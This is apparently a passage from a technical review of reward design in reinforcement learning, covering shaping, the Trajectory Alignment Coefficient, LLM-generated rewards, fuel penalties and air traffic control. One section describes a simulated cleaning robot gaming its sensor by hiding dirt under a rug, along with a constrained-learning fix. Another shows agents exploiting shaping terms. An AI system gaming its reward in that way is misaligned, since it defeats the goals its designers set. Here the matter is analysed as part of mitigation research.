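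Another participant, P23, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. Compared with drinking, nine good meals gain 4.5 points, and each thirsty step on the way back loses 0.55. If the food is three moves away, the walk back loses 1.65 points, so the trip is worthwhile. If it is nine moves away, the walk loses 4.95, and the agent scores higher by staying at the water. A designer who trained and watched agents only in the layout with the closer food would not have noticed the problem.

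To look for overfitting, the researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each participant had tried, regardless of which algorithm the participant had used. A final reward counted as overfit if another reward from the same session beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps, out of a million, with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure. The threshold is only four steps per episode, so a stricter one might give a lower figure. Some cases were extreme, however. P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN agents about 138,000 fed steps, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave them about 1,000. The far larger numbers in the second reward may have caused the drop, since they can make neural-network training unstable.

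Booth and colleagues point out that they tested only one small domain, and one with an exact measure of success, which many real tasks lack. All but one of the participants were students, and they had an hour rather than weeks. A bonus for the agents that stayed fed most over training also gave people a reason to add shaping for speed. The 97% figure is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than it looks. The rewards that favoured drinking are harder to attribute to the bonus, because an agent that never eats could not win it.

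The researchers advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Knox also separates true reward from shaping, and the researchers add a reason to do so, which is that the best shaping depends on the algorithm.

### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can catch many of these mistakes before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the designer ranks the same examples by their return, and the score is Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

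$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's. Without ties, the score is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$.

They illustrate it with Knox's driving reward, which favours a car that crashes on one trip in ten over one that stays parked. The other two cases are a successful trip and a certain crash. Most people would prefer the parked car, so their ranking and the reward's disagree on that pair. They agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

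The same calculation works for the four flights compared earlier. Their true order is direct, along the track, loiter and then arrive, and loiter without arriving. The score depends on the bonus for each step near the track:

| Bonus per step | Score | Flight with the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1.0 | Direct |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | Along the track |
| 0.05 | −0.67 | Loiter near the track, then arrive |

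At the weight that gives a fairly high score of 0.67, the top-ranked flight already burns 30 kg more fuel than it should. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, but an agent that learns well will follow the top-ranked flight. The designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the compared examples start from the same distribution of states, at least in tasks that never end. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change it either. A designer can therefore use the coefficient to find harmful shaping without false alarms about the safe kind. Shi and Knox's interview uses a person's choices to narrow down the weights, whereas a designer can compute the coefficient for any finished reward.

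Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient in Hungry Thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes and repeatedly chose between two rewards. With only the rewards to go on, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. They also rated the task as less work when they had the coefficient. The researchers judged the rewards by training agents with three algorithms and many settings, which guards against overfitting to one of them.

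The researchers generated the "expert" ranking in this study from the true measure of success. The result therefore shows that people choose better when they have a reliable score, but not how well a real expert could rank the episodes or how long that would take. Scores from 12 episodes closely tracked scores from 1,200, so the ranking can be short, at least in an environment this small.

### From choosing rewards to setting weights

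*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with a human expert. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All eleven could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

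The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights. Agents using weights from the six people who had the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups are so small that different participants could easily have produced a different gap. The control group's average and standard error are both 0.20, which is what one near-perfect reward and four complete failures would give. Agents trained on the standard Lunar Lander reward landed on the pad every time.

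The coefficient didn't save much labour. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer adjust the weights to agree with the expert's choices. A small change in a weight usually leaves the number of agreements unchanged, so a learning algorithm can't use that count to tell which way to adjust the weights. They replaced each agreement or disagreement with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns. The function levels off when the difference is large, so a few mistaken labels have little effect on the weights. Agents trained with the learned weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as well as agents trained with weights that people had set using the coefficient.

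In Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, this method was used to teach different driving styles. It learned a collision penalty near zero from examples labelled to favour aggressive driving and a penalty of 2.4 from examples labelled to favour timid driving, compared with 0.5 in the standard reward. The method reproduces the preferences in the labels. If a controller ranks flights from a radar replay, which shows positions but not fuel, the learned weights will reflect tidiness again. The designer therefore has to show fuel, delay and instruction counts next to each replay.

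### Letting a language model search

Another way to save labour is to have a language model write the rewards. The best-known system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trained an agent on each, scored the agents with a measure called the fitness function, and gave GPT-4 the best reward with a summary of how each of its terms had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds and each task had five searches, so Eureka tried 400 candidates per task, far more than a person would.

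Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the researchers used algorithm settings tuned for the experts' rewards. But Eureka also used those settings to search for its rewards, so the results are little evidence of how the rewards would perform with another algorithm.

The search improves only what the fitness function measures. For the two running robots, an "ant" and a humanoid, that was the distance gained towards a target. None of the 29 fitness functions includes energy or effort. GPT-4 might add a penalty for effort, but the search will keep it only if it helps the robot run, or at least does no harm. Ignoring effort fits the stated task, which was to run as fast as possible, but an operator who pays for electricity would also care about energy use. In the aircraft example, a fitness function that counts arrivals would not distinguish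 the direct flight from the one along the track, which uses more fuel.

Eureka's final scores take the best of ten checkpoints from each training run, so they would record the peak even if performance then collapsed, as it did for the mountain cars trained on human approval. Eureka's instructions to GPT-4 also recommend rescaling any term that is much larger than the others. One term can still dominate after rescaling, because dominance depends on how much a term's total differs between policies.

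Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not capture what people want. They ran a version of their search in which a person watched the humanoid and described in words what to change. When 20 other people compared videos, most preferred the resulting robot to the one from the automatic search. It ran a little slower, but its gait was steadier and looked safer.

Much of the later work improves the search itself. *R²E* (2026), for instance, gives language models different roles instead of sending many identical requests for candidates. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) states that the fitness function "crucially controls the optimization". A better search will find gaps in that function faster.

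Some newer systems do measure operating results. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) scores each policy by the performance of a simulated satellite network. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) measures the total energy a drone uses while serving devices on the ground. A reward designed by a language model, with energy as one of its terms, cut that total by up to 6.8% compared with a hand-written reward. An operator would also want a measure of service quality, because the energy total doesn't show whether the drone served the devices less well.

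Designers can also account for effort in the instructions to the language model. *DrEureka* (2024), which designs rewards for real robots, prompts a language model to put safety ahead of performance and to penalize jerky or fast movements that might burn out the motors. This is better than leaving effort out, but the model's weighting of motor wear against falls is still a guess.

Other systems don't use a human-written fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses language models to derive the measures from a task description and to evaluate the candidates. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use a model that can interpret video to compare pairs of trained drivers from footage and recorded driving data. They also use the alignment coefficient to discard unpromising rewards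 before training. They report drivers competitive with GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players. They avoid a fitness function because good racing is hard to define in numbers, which is a fair reason. But fuel use is easy to define, and a model that evaluates drivers from footage and a short description may miss it.

Choosing a reward before training is complete creates another risk, because drift may appear only later. Full training in Gran Turismo takes about ten days, so the researchers chose between rewards after 300 training periods and gave only the final choice the full 1,500. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, likewise uses tests that need little computation to reject candidates before training the rest in full. These shortcuts make large searches practical. Both systems train fully at the end, when a designer can check the operational metrics.

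### A tuning protocol

Whether a person or a language model proposes the weights, the designer can keep taste out of the objective by tuning the shaping alone.

1. **Fix the true reward before training.** Take its weights from the operator, and change them only if the operator's priorities change or the reward turns out to omit an outcome. An ugly replay is not a reason.
2. **Train on the true reward by itself.** If the agent learns, shaping may be unnecessary, as it was in Hungry Thirsty. If not, the run still provides a baseline.
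3. **Rank about a dozen varied episodes.** Include the loops and early exits that each shaping term might encourage, and show fuel, delay and workload beside each one. Reject any shaped reward that puts the wrong episode first, whatever its overall score.
4. **Tune only the shaping weights.** Choose between them by the undiscounted true return at the end of full-length training, and plot that return throughout, so that a late fall is visible. In an automated search, use the true return as the fitness function.
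5. **Repeat the test with a second algorithm and another discount factor.** If the shaping fails there, record it as a setting that belongs to the original algorithm, and tune it again whenever the algorithm changes.
6. **Test on harder layouts than those used for tuning.** For aircraft, these might include the longest routes and the strongest winds. If the shaped reward ranks the wrong policy first in any of them, it is invalid for the task and needs a smaller weight or a potential-based form. Where training on every layout would cost too much, the designer can compare returns by hand, as with the food nine moves from the water.

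## Controlling fuel use with prices, schedules and limits

The tuning protocol assumes that the true reward already includes a sensible penalty for fuel use. Few operators have such a penalty ready, and even when the designer knows the right one, an agent may be unable to learn under it. Designers can set a fixed penalty per unit of fuel, raise the penalty gradually during training, or set a limit on fuel use and let the training program find the penalty.

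### A fixed price

Spacecraft propellant use is usually measured by delta-v, the total change in speed that the thrusters produce, in metres per second. In a typical example, van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection Using Illumination*, trained a small simulated spacecraft to inspect a larger one, modelled as a sphere covered in points. The agent has to see each point while that point is sunlit. Every ten seconds, it sets its thrust along three axes. It earns 0.1 for each new point and loses 1 if it comes within 15 metres of the sphere's centre, which counts as a crash. At every step it also loses $w$ times the delta-v used in that step. The episode ends when the agent has seen every point, crashes, drifts more than 800 metres away or runs out of time after about 3.4 hours.

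The researchers found $w$ hard to tune. When it was too high, the agent learned to end the episode as quickly as possible to stop the penalties, and when it was too low, the agent practically ignored fuel. They do not report the weights at which this happened, but some arithmetic shows how narrow the range of workable weights can be.

At $w = 0.1$, the weight used to judge finished agents, the reward for seeing a new point offsets the penalty for 1 m/s of delta-v. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg and a maximum thrust of 1 newton per axis, so one step at half thrust on all three axes uses 1.25 m/s and lowers the reward by 0.125. An untrained agent that fires like this loses reward unless it sees more than one new point per step, and after eight steps its fuel penalty equals the penalty for a crash. Coasting would be better than crashing because it uses no fuel and still brings some points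 into view. But the agent explores by varying its thrust at random, so it probably learns to end the run early before it learns to coast.

At $w = 0.001$, by contrast, the reward for inspecting a new point equals the penalty for using 100 m/s of delta-v, more than five times what a trained agent used for an entire inspection.

The fuel price that suits a trained agent can therefore be too high for a beginner. In a later version of the task, with 99 points, a full inspection earns a reward of 9.9. An agent that uses 18 m/s for the inspection has a positive net reward at any price below 0.55 per m/s. For a beginner that uses 100 m/s to find 30 points (an invented figure), the price must be below 0.03. Knox and colleagues found the same difficulty with crash penalties in driving.

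### When no price works

Adding a shaping term can leave no workable fuel price. In the earlier aircraft example, the agent earned 10 for arriving and 0.05 for each step near the reference track. The table shows how the undiscounted return changes as the fuel price rises. Leaving early means flying out through the side of the airspace, away from the track, after 20 steps and 10 kg of fuel.

| Price per kg | Direct (100 kg) | Along the track (130 kg) | Loiter, then arrive (500 kg) | Leave early (10 kg) |
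|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 16.5 | **35.0** | −0.5 |
| 0.15 | −3.0 | **3.5** | −15.0 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | −13.0 | −9.5 | −65.0 | **−2.5** |

Loitering has the highest return when fuel is priced below 0.1 per kilogram, flying along the track is best between 0.1 and about 0.19, and leaving early is best above that. The direct route is not the best option at any price. It collects 11 fewer points than the track route and burns 30 kg less fuel, so it beats the track route only above 0.37. It collects 12 more points than leaving early but burns 90 kg more, so it beats leaving early only below 0.13.

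Without the track bonus, the direct flight ranks first at any fuel price up to 0.11. The fault is therefore in the shaping, and a designer who responds to wasted fuel by raising the fuel price may replace one failure with another. Reducing the bonus, or giving it a potential-based form, would solve the problem without changing the fuel price.

### Raising the price during training

To get past the beginner's problem, van Wijk and colleagues started with a low price and raised it as the agent improved. They took the idea from curriculum learning, in which a program trains on easy cases before hard ones. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, used the same rule:

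- The weight $w$ starts at 0.001.
- If the agent saw more than 90% of the points on average in the last training iteration, $w$ rises by 0.00005.
- If it saw less than 80%, $w$ falls by 0.00005.
- Between 80% and 90%, $w$ stays the same, and it never leaves the range from 0.001 to 0.1.

The price reaches its maximum only after 1,980 increases. At one iteration every 1,500 steps, this takes at least 3 million steps. Training lasted 10 million steps in the 2023 study and 5 million in the later one.

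In the 2023 study, the fully trained agents saw 99.83% of the points and used 18.08 m/s. Agents trained with a stricter lighting model, which rejected points that were too bright or too dark, saw 98.82% and used 16.25 m/s. These agents were already seeing nearly all the points after 250,000 steps, when the fuel penalty weight could not yet have reached 0.01. Their fuel use then declined gradually while coverage stayed high, which is the pattern the schedule was meant to produce. However, neither study trained agents with a fixed weight for comparison, so their results don't show how much fuel the schedule saved.

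Learning curves can be misleading when a schedule raises the weight of the fuel penalty during training, because the return can fall even if the agent is using less fuel than before. Both studies avoided this problem by evaluating agents at a constant weight of 0.1.

Hamilton and colleagues kept the reward and schedule the same but changed what the agent could observe. Besides its position and velocity, an agent could receive the direction of the sun, the direction of a cluster of unseen points, and a count of the points seen so far. They trained ten agents for each of the eight combinations. The table gives results for five combinations, averaged over the middle half of the test runs.

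| Extra information | Points seen, out of 99 | Runs that saw every point | Delta-v (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and unseen points | 98.26 | 71% | 3.23 |
| All three | 96.76 | 48% | 5.18 |
| None | 98.74 | 83% | 13.62 |
| Count and sun | 85.84 | 0% | 52.80 |
| Count only | 90.08 | 4% | 56.29 |

Fuel use varied by a factor of 17 under the same pricing rule. A designer who sees high fuel use should therefore check what the agent can observe before changing the reward. These figures cannot be compared with the 2023 ones because the thrusters in the later study could fire only at 0.1 newtons.

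The schedule may have contributed to the worst results. The agents that received both the count and the sun's direction finished with about 87% coverage, within the range where the fuel penalty stops rising. If they spent much of their training there, they never faced the full penalty. Hamilton and colleagues do not report the penalty weight that each group reached, and this explanation is incomplete, because agents with only the sun's direction saw about as many points as those with only the count but used 8.20 m/s. Still, any schedule tied to success penalizes fuel use less when agents do the main task badly. The designer should record the final penalty weight with the results.

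A schedule also needs to end at the right fuel penalty. At a final penalty of 0.1 per m/s, the agents with no extra information completed the inspection more often than those that received the sun's direction and the unseen points, but they scored 8.00 against 9.32. They used about 10 m/s more, which lowered their reward by about a point, while the last few points on the sphere add only 0.1 each. If the operator needs every part of the spacecraft inspected, this reward ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and the schedule can't correct that.

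### Letting a limit set the price

This schedule treats coverage as a requirement and raises the price of fuel as long as the agent meets it. Constrained reinforcement learning makes such requirements explicit. The designer states a limit on a cost, such as 10 m/s per inspection, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect it. If $R$ is the expected return without a fuel term, $C$ the expected fuel use and $d$ the limit, the task is

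$$\text{maximise } R \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \le d$$

The usual method converts the limit back into a price, called the multiplier and written $\lambda$. The agent trains on $R - \lambda C$, and the program updates the multiplier from time to time by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it. With a limit of 10 m/s and $\eta = 0.005$, three updates might go as follows (the agent's fuel use is invented):

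| Update | Price before | Delta-v used | Calculation | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 + 0.005 × 20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.10 + 0.005 × 6 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.13 − 0.005 × 2 | 0.12 |

A limit is often easier to state than a price, because an operator may know how much propellant is in the tank but not what a metre per second is worth. The final multiplier gives the price that the limit implies. If it settles at 0.12, for example, 1 m/s is worth 1.2 new points on the sphere, and the operator can judge whether that is reasonable.

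Training can also oscillate. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05, ten times as large. The first update raises the price from 0 to 1.0, at which the fuel penalty for a full inspection using 10 m/s slightly exceeds the 9.9 points it earns. The agent stops firing its thrusters and uses no fuel, so the price falls to 0.5. If the agent has not relearned the task by the next update, the price falls to 0, and the agent goes back to using 30 m/s. Its fuel use over the cycle is 30, 0 and 0 m/s. The average of 10 m/s meets the limit, but none of the three policies is what the operator wanted. Smaller adjustments reduce the swings, though the price then takes longer to settle.

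Even with a stable price, a limit on average fuel use may not correct a bad shaping term. If the aircraft has an average limit of 110 kg, the direct flight satisfies it and earns 12 points before fuel. But an agent that follows the track on five flights out of six and leaves through the side on the sixth also burns (5 × 130 + 10)/6 = 110 kg on average, and it earns 19.2 points. The constrained optimum therefore abandons a sixth of its flights to offset the fuel wasted on the others.

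A limit on every flight rules this out, because no flight along the track can then burn 130 kg. Of the remaining flights in the table, the direct one has the highest return. The average price alone does not guarantee that every flight stays within the limit, so the designer has to block actions or end the episode when the budget runs out.

Someone still has to choose the limit. A limit of 110 kg works here because it lies between 100 and 130 kg. In a strong headwind even the direct flight might exceed it, and with a tailwind the track might stay under it. Below the limit, the multiplier can fall to zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving more fuel. An operator who values every kilogram would need a price as well as a limit.

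### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

Few experiments measure the gap between a training reward and the true reward before and after a designer adds a cost. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this for a simulated robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The training reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, plus a potential-based term to guide the robot's movement. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug, which raises the sensor's count just as much. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

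Osei defined a cost of 1 for each unit of dirt covered, plus 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor is in the bin, under a rug or still with the robot, so

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{cost}$$

The cost therefore equals the gap between the two rewards.

The robot trained on the sensor alone covered two units and delivered none, a gap of 2. The robot trained with the cost covered none and delivered two, with a sensor gain of 3 and a gap of 1. The first robot's figures are slightly inconsistent. Osei reports that both robots finished with 23 clean-looking squares, and 20 look clean at the start, so the first robot's gain should also have been 3 and its gap may have been 3 rather than 2.

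Osei presents the method as constrained learning, but the multiplier stayed at 2.0 throughout training, so the robot faced a fixed penalty for gaming the sensor rather than a limit on it. Covering dirt gains 1 and loses 2, a net loss of 1. The penalty is weaker against picking dirt up and never delivering it, because it comes only at the end and the discount factor is 0.95. If the robot picks up dirt 14 or more steps before the end, the reward outweighs the discounted penalty. The remaining gap of 1 came from a unit the robot was still carrying, which fits this explanation, though the robot may have run out of time.

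The penalty was combined with another change, in which half of each training batch came from 20 recorded episodes of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot. Removing the gain from covering dirt does not by itself teach a robot the longer sequence of moves needed to deliver it. The experiment used one layout, with a single final run reported for each robot, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement of how well such penalties work.

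The equation shows that a limit of zero cost would guarantee that every square the sensor registered as cleaned was truly clean. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy that limit. Osei could write an exact cost only because both ways of fooling the sensor were known in advance. An exact cost is easier to write for fuel, because a simulator can measure fuel use directly.

### Three rewards for avoiding collisions

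Satellite operators receive warnings of possible collisions days in advance and must decide whether and when to move. An early manoeuvre usually needs less propellant, because a small change in speed has longer to shift the satellite's position. But in many cases the estimated risk falls as tracking improves, and an early manoeuvre turns out to have been unnecessary.

Kuhl, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance*, wrote the reward for this decision almost entirely in delta-v. The reward subtracts the delta-v of any manoeuvre. It also subtracts 0.5 if the collision probability is still above 1 in 100,000 at the closest approach. A typical manoeuvre subtracts about 0.012, so the risk penalty equals roughly 42 manoeuvres. At its last chance to manoeuvre, the satellite should therefore wait only if the probability of incurring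 the penalty is below about 2.4%.

Kuhl and colleagues used a planner that simulates possible futures before each decision, rather than a trained policy. They compared it with nine fixed rules on 90,000 simulated encounters. Under each rule, the spacecraft waits until a set time before the closest approach, from 72 hours down to 8, and then moves if the risk is too high. Compared with the 24-hour rule, their best planner used 36% less delta-v when the danger was real and 26% less when it would have faded. Compared with the 72-hour rule, it used about 1% more in the first case and about 1% less in the second. Nearly all the saving over the 24-hour rule therefore came from moving early, which a simple rule could also do. The researchers caution that moving early may be less valuable where tracking information improves differently than in their simulation.

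Another version of the planner replaced the risk penalty with a deadline and assumed that the satellite would deal with any remaining risk eight hours before the encounter. It removed the danger in 98.2% or 99.4% of unsafe encounters, depending on the search method, compared with 99.9% or 99.8% for the versions with the penalty. In some encounters the risk rose above the threshold after the deadline, so checking the limit at the last update did not guarantee safety at the encounter.

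A weighted sum of fuel and risk gives less clear results. In *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a weight of 0.25 on fuel and 0.75 on risk, and compared it with a 24-hour rule.

| Encounters | Policy | Total propellant | Propellant per manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Trained | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
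| Simulated | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical | Trained | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

On historical warnings, the trained policy used a third less propellant per manoeuvre than the 24-hour rule but more in total. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 230 manoeuvres for the policy and 130 for the rule. The average alone would not have shown the increase. The comparison also favours the policy if Kuhl and colleagues' finding that rules that act earlier save fuel applies here.

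Ferrara and colleagues varied the weight on fuel. The policy's decisions hardly changed for weights between 0 and 0.5. At higher weights, it moved less often when risk was high and more often when risk was low, and with all the weight on fuel it never moved. This is the fixed-price failure again, but a wide range of weights worked, perhaps because the reward had only two terms and both measured outcomes.

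Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026) used many more reward terms in *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*. At every step, their agent earns points for surviving, for its distance from the nearest debris, for its predicted miss distance, and for coasting. It also earns a bonus every 100 steps, and loses points for a collision and through several penalties on delta-v. They tested it on 1,000 encounters with little warning, in which a satellite that did nothing collided after 64 steps on average.

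| Controller | Collision-free episodes | Average steps | Fuel per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 97.5% | 976 | 254 kg |
| Second learning algorithm (DQN) | 38.0% | 320 | 46 kg |
| Rule-based | 20.7% | 277 | 138 kg |
| Planned burns | 27.5% | 321 | 4 kg |

According to the paper's introduction, the agent used less fuel than the baselines, but it actually used more than any of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a satellite that collides early stops burning fuel. The agent used about 260 kg per collision-free episode, compared with 670 kg for the rule-based controller and 15 kg for planned burns. None of the baselines avoided collisions reliably, so the results do not show how much fuel a competent controller would have needed.

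Luna and colleagues consider the extra fuel acceptable partly because the agent's average reward was nearly five times that of the rule-based controller. But that reward adds 1 point for each metre of separation at every step, up to 8 km, and 2 more for each metre of predicted miss distance, while it subtracts about half a point for each 1 m/s of delta-v. Distance added 34.8 million points per episode and the direct penalty on delta-v subtracted about 800, so the reward cannot show whether the extra fuel was justified.

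The researchers trained with different weights, so distance did not necessarily dominate training as well. Under the training weights, the two distance terms could earn at most 4.6 points per step, or about 4,500 over a 976-step episode. The penalty for the agent's 888 m/s of delta-v would have been between 4,300 and 7,100 points, depending on how close it was to debris when it fired, before any extra penalties for large burns. Fuel therefore carried substantial weight in training, and the high consumption needs another explanation, such as the short warning or incomplete learning. Luna and colleagues attribute it to a reward imbalance and plan to rebalance the terms, but they would first need to break down the return using the training weights.

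## Controlling workload: an air traffic control example

A simulator can measure fuel use directly, but workload depends partly on how demanding a task feels to the person doing it. Carvell and colleagues, from the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, therefore counted instructions when they trained the aircraft-steering policies introduced earlier. In their January 2026 paper, they treat keeping this count low as a key objective of air traffic control, because instructions take up radio time and the attention of pilots and controllers.

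They criticise earlier research on reinforcement learning for air traffic control because it often left this objective out. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, for example, Brittain and Wei (2019) let each aircraft change speed every 12 seconds and based the reward on its distance from other aircraft. With this kind of reward, an agent can order 300 speed changes an hour without penalty, as long as the aircraft stay apart.

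### The reward

With two aircraft to steer, the agent has five actions at each of the 300 six-second steps: do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. The reward includes the centreline term introduced earlier, $e^{-(d/6)^2} - 1$, and an action damping term that discourages frequent instructions:

$$r_a = \frac{n}{10} - 1 \quad \text{if } n < 10, \qquad r_a = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

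Here $n$ is the number of steps since the last instruction, and ten steps take one minute.

At the end of the episode, the agent earns 5 points for each of three results: leaving at the right exit and level, staying inside the sector, and issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. It earns another 20 for achieving all three, so the maximum is 35.

Some policies also had to keep the two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart. For these, the researchers added a separation term:

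$$r_s = \left(\frac{D}{150} - 1\right) e^{-(m/5)^2}$$

$D$ is the current distance between the aircraft in miles, and $m$ is the smallest distance the simulator predicts if neither turns. Two aircraft 50 miles apart and due to pass within 5 miles lose 0.25 points per step before weighting. If they are due to pass 10 miles apart, they lose about 0.01. The term therefore penalises a dangerous heading long before the aircraft are close. Controllers likewise issue instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows.

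| Policy | Centreline weight | Damping weight | Separation weight | Terminal bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, undamped | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | All except the one for few instructions |
| Steering, damped | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | All |
| Steering and avoidance | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | All |

The researchers found these weights by testing a range of settings and checking how often the agent met the three terminal criteria. Trial and error against a written target is better than adjusting the weights until replays look tidy. However, the target includes neither fuel nor distance flown, and its limit on instructions is loose, allowing up to 58 between two aircraft.

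### What the terms add up to

The paper does not compare the totals of its reward terms, but they can be calculated from its published formulas. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 35 points at step 300 is worth 35 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 1.7 points, at the start. By the accumulation formula given earlier, a penalty of 1 point at every step adds up to about 95 points. An aircraft that stays only 0.8 miles off its centreline therefore loses as much as all the terminal bonuses are worth, and one that stays 2 miles off loses about 10 points.

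These figures assume that the bonuses arrive at step 300. An aircraft flying at 450 knots would cross the 120-mile sector in about 160 steps. If the episode ended then, the bonuses would be worth 7 points at the start, and the largest centreline penalty would still be much larger, at about 80.

This imbalance does little harm to basic navigation, because following the centreline leads to the correct exit. It matters when a good flight would leave the centreline, or when staying exactly on it takes many instructions.

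Without damping, turns carry no penalty, so the agent gains from correcting any deviation, however small. The damping term penalises each turn. If $n$ restarts at zero with each instruction, an isolated turn incurs penalties of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, for a total of 5.5, or about 1.4 points at a weight of 0.25. Returning to the centreline takes at least two turns, one towards it and one to straighten out, which together lose about 2.75 points if they are at least a minute apart. An aircraft 1 mile off its route loses 0.027 points per step, so correcting its course increases the total reward only if it would otherwise stay there for more than about ten minutes. At 2 miles off, the threshold is less than three minutes.

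### How the number of instructions fell

Each figure below is an average over 100 test episodes with two aircraft. "Merged" means that the program combined repeated turns into one instruction.

| Policy | Actions available | Instructions per episode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, undamped | 5 | 113.0 | 15.9 |
| Steering, damped | 5 | 14.5 | 6.6 |
| Steering, damped and merged | 5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
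| Steering, damped, with large turns | 37 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Avoidance, merged | 5 | 81.2 | 13.2 |
| Avoidance, with large turns | 37 | 126.3 | 12.3 |

The undamped policy swung left and right across the centreline, as expected from the arithmetic. The damped policy issued 87% fewer instructions, but the undamped policy had also trained without the terminal bonus for few instructions, so the comparison changes two things at once. Damping probably accounts for most of the reduction, because the agent's observations include the time since the last instruction but not the number issued so far, and it therefore had no information about how close it was to the limit of 30. Only a run with the bonus and no damping would show how much of the reduction is due to damping.

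After training, the program merges identical consecutive turns into one instruction. When the policy selects a turn, the program updates the aircraft's assigned heading and queries the policy again before any simulated time passes. It keeps adding identical turns until the policy selects no action, the other aircraft or a turn in the opposite direction. Seven right turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees", which takes no longer to say on the radio than a single 10-degree turn.

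Merging also makes the damping penalty more sensible. The agent loses about 2.9 points for seven consecutive turns, compared with 9.6 for seven turns at least a minute apart. Once the program merges the consecutive turns into one call, the penalty for a 70-degree turn is about twice that for a 10-degree turn, which is closer to the real workload.

The alternative was to let the policy choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, which gives 37 actions for two aircraft. This policy issued the fewest instructions in the table, slightly fewer than the merged one. Carvell and colleagues say the difference is not statistically significant, citing the standard deviation of about 3. With 100 episodes per policy, their figures give a p-value of about 0.05, so the result is borderline. Despite the low instruction count, the researchers saw inefficient turns and overcorrection in the 37-action policy's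 flights.

### Keeping aircraft apart takes more instructions

The avoidance policies trained for 2 million steps without the separation term and another 30 million with it. The 37-action policy let the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other in nine of the 100 test episodes. The merged policy did so in only one, but it averaged 81.2 instructions per episode, eleven times as many as the merged policy trained for steering alone. An example flight in the paper needed only 7 instructions, which is far from typical.

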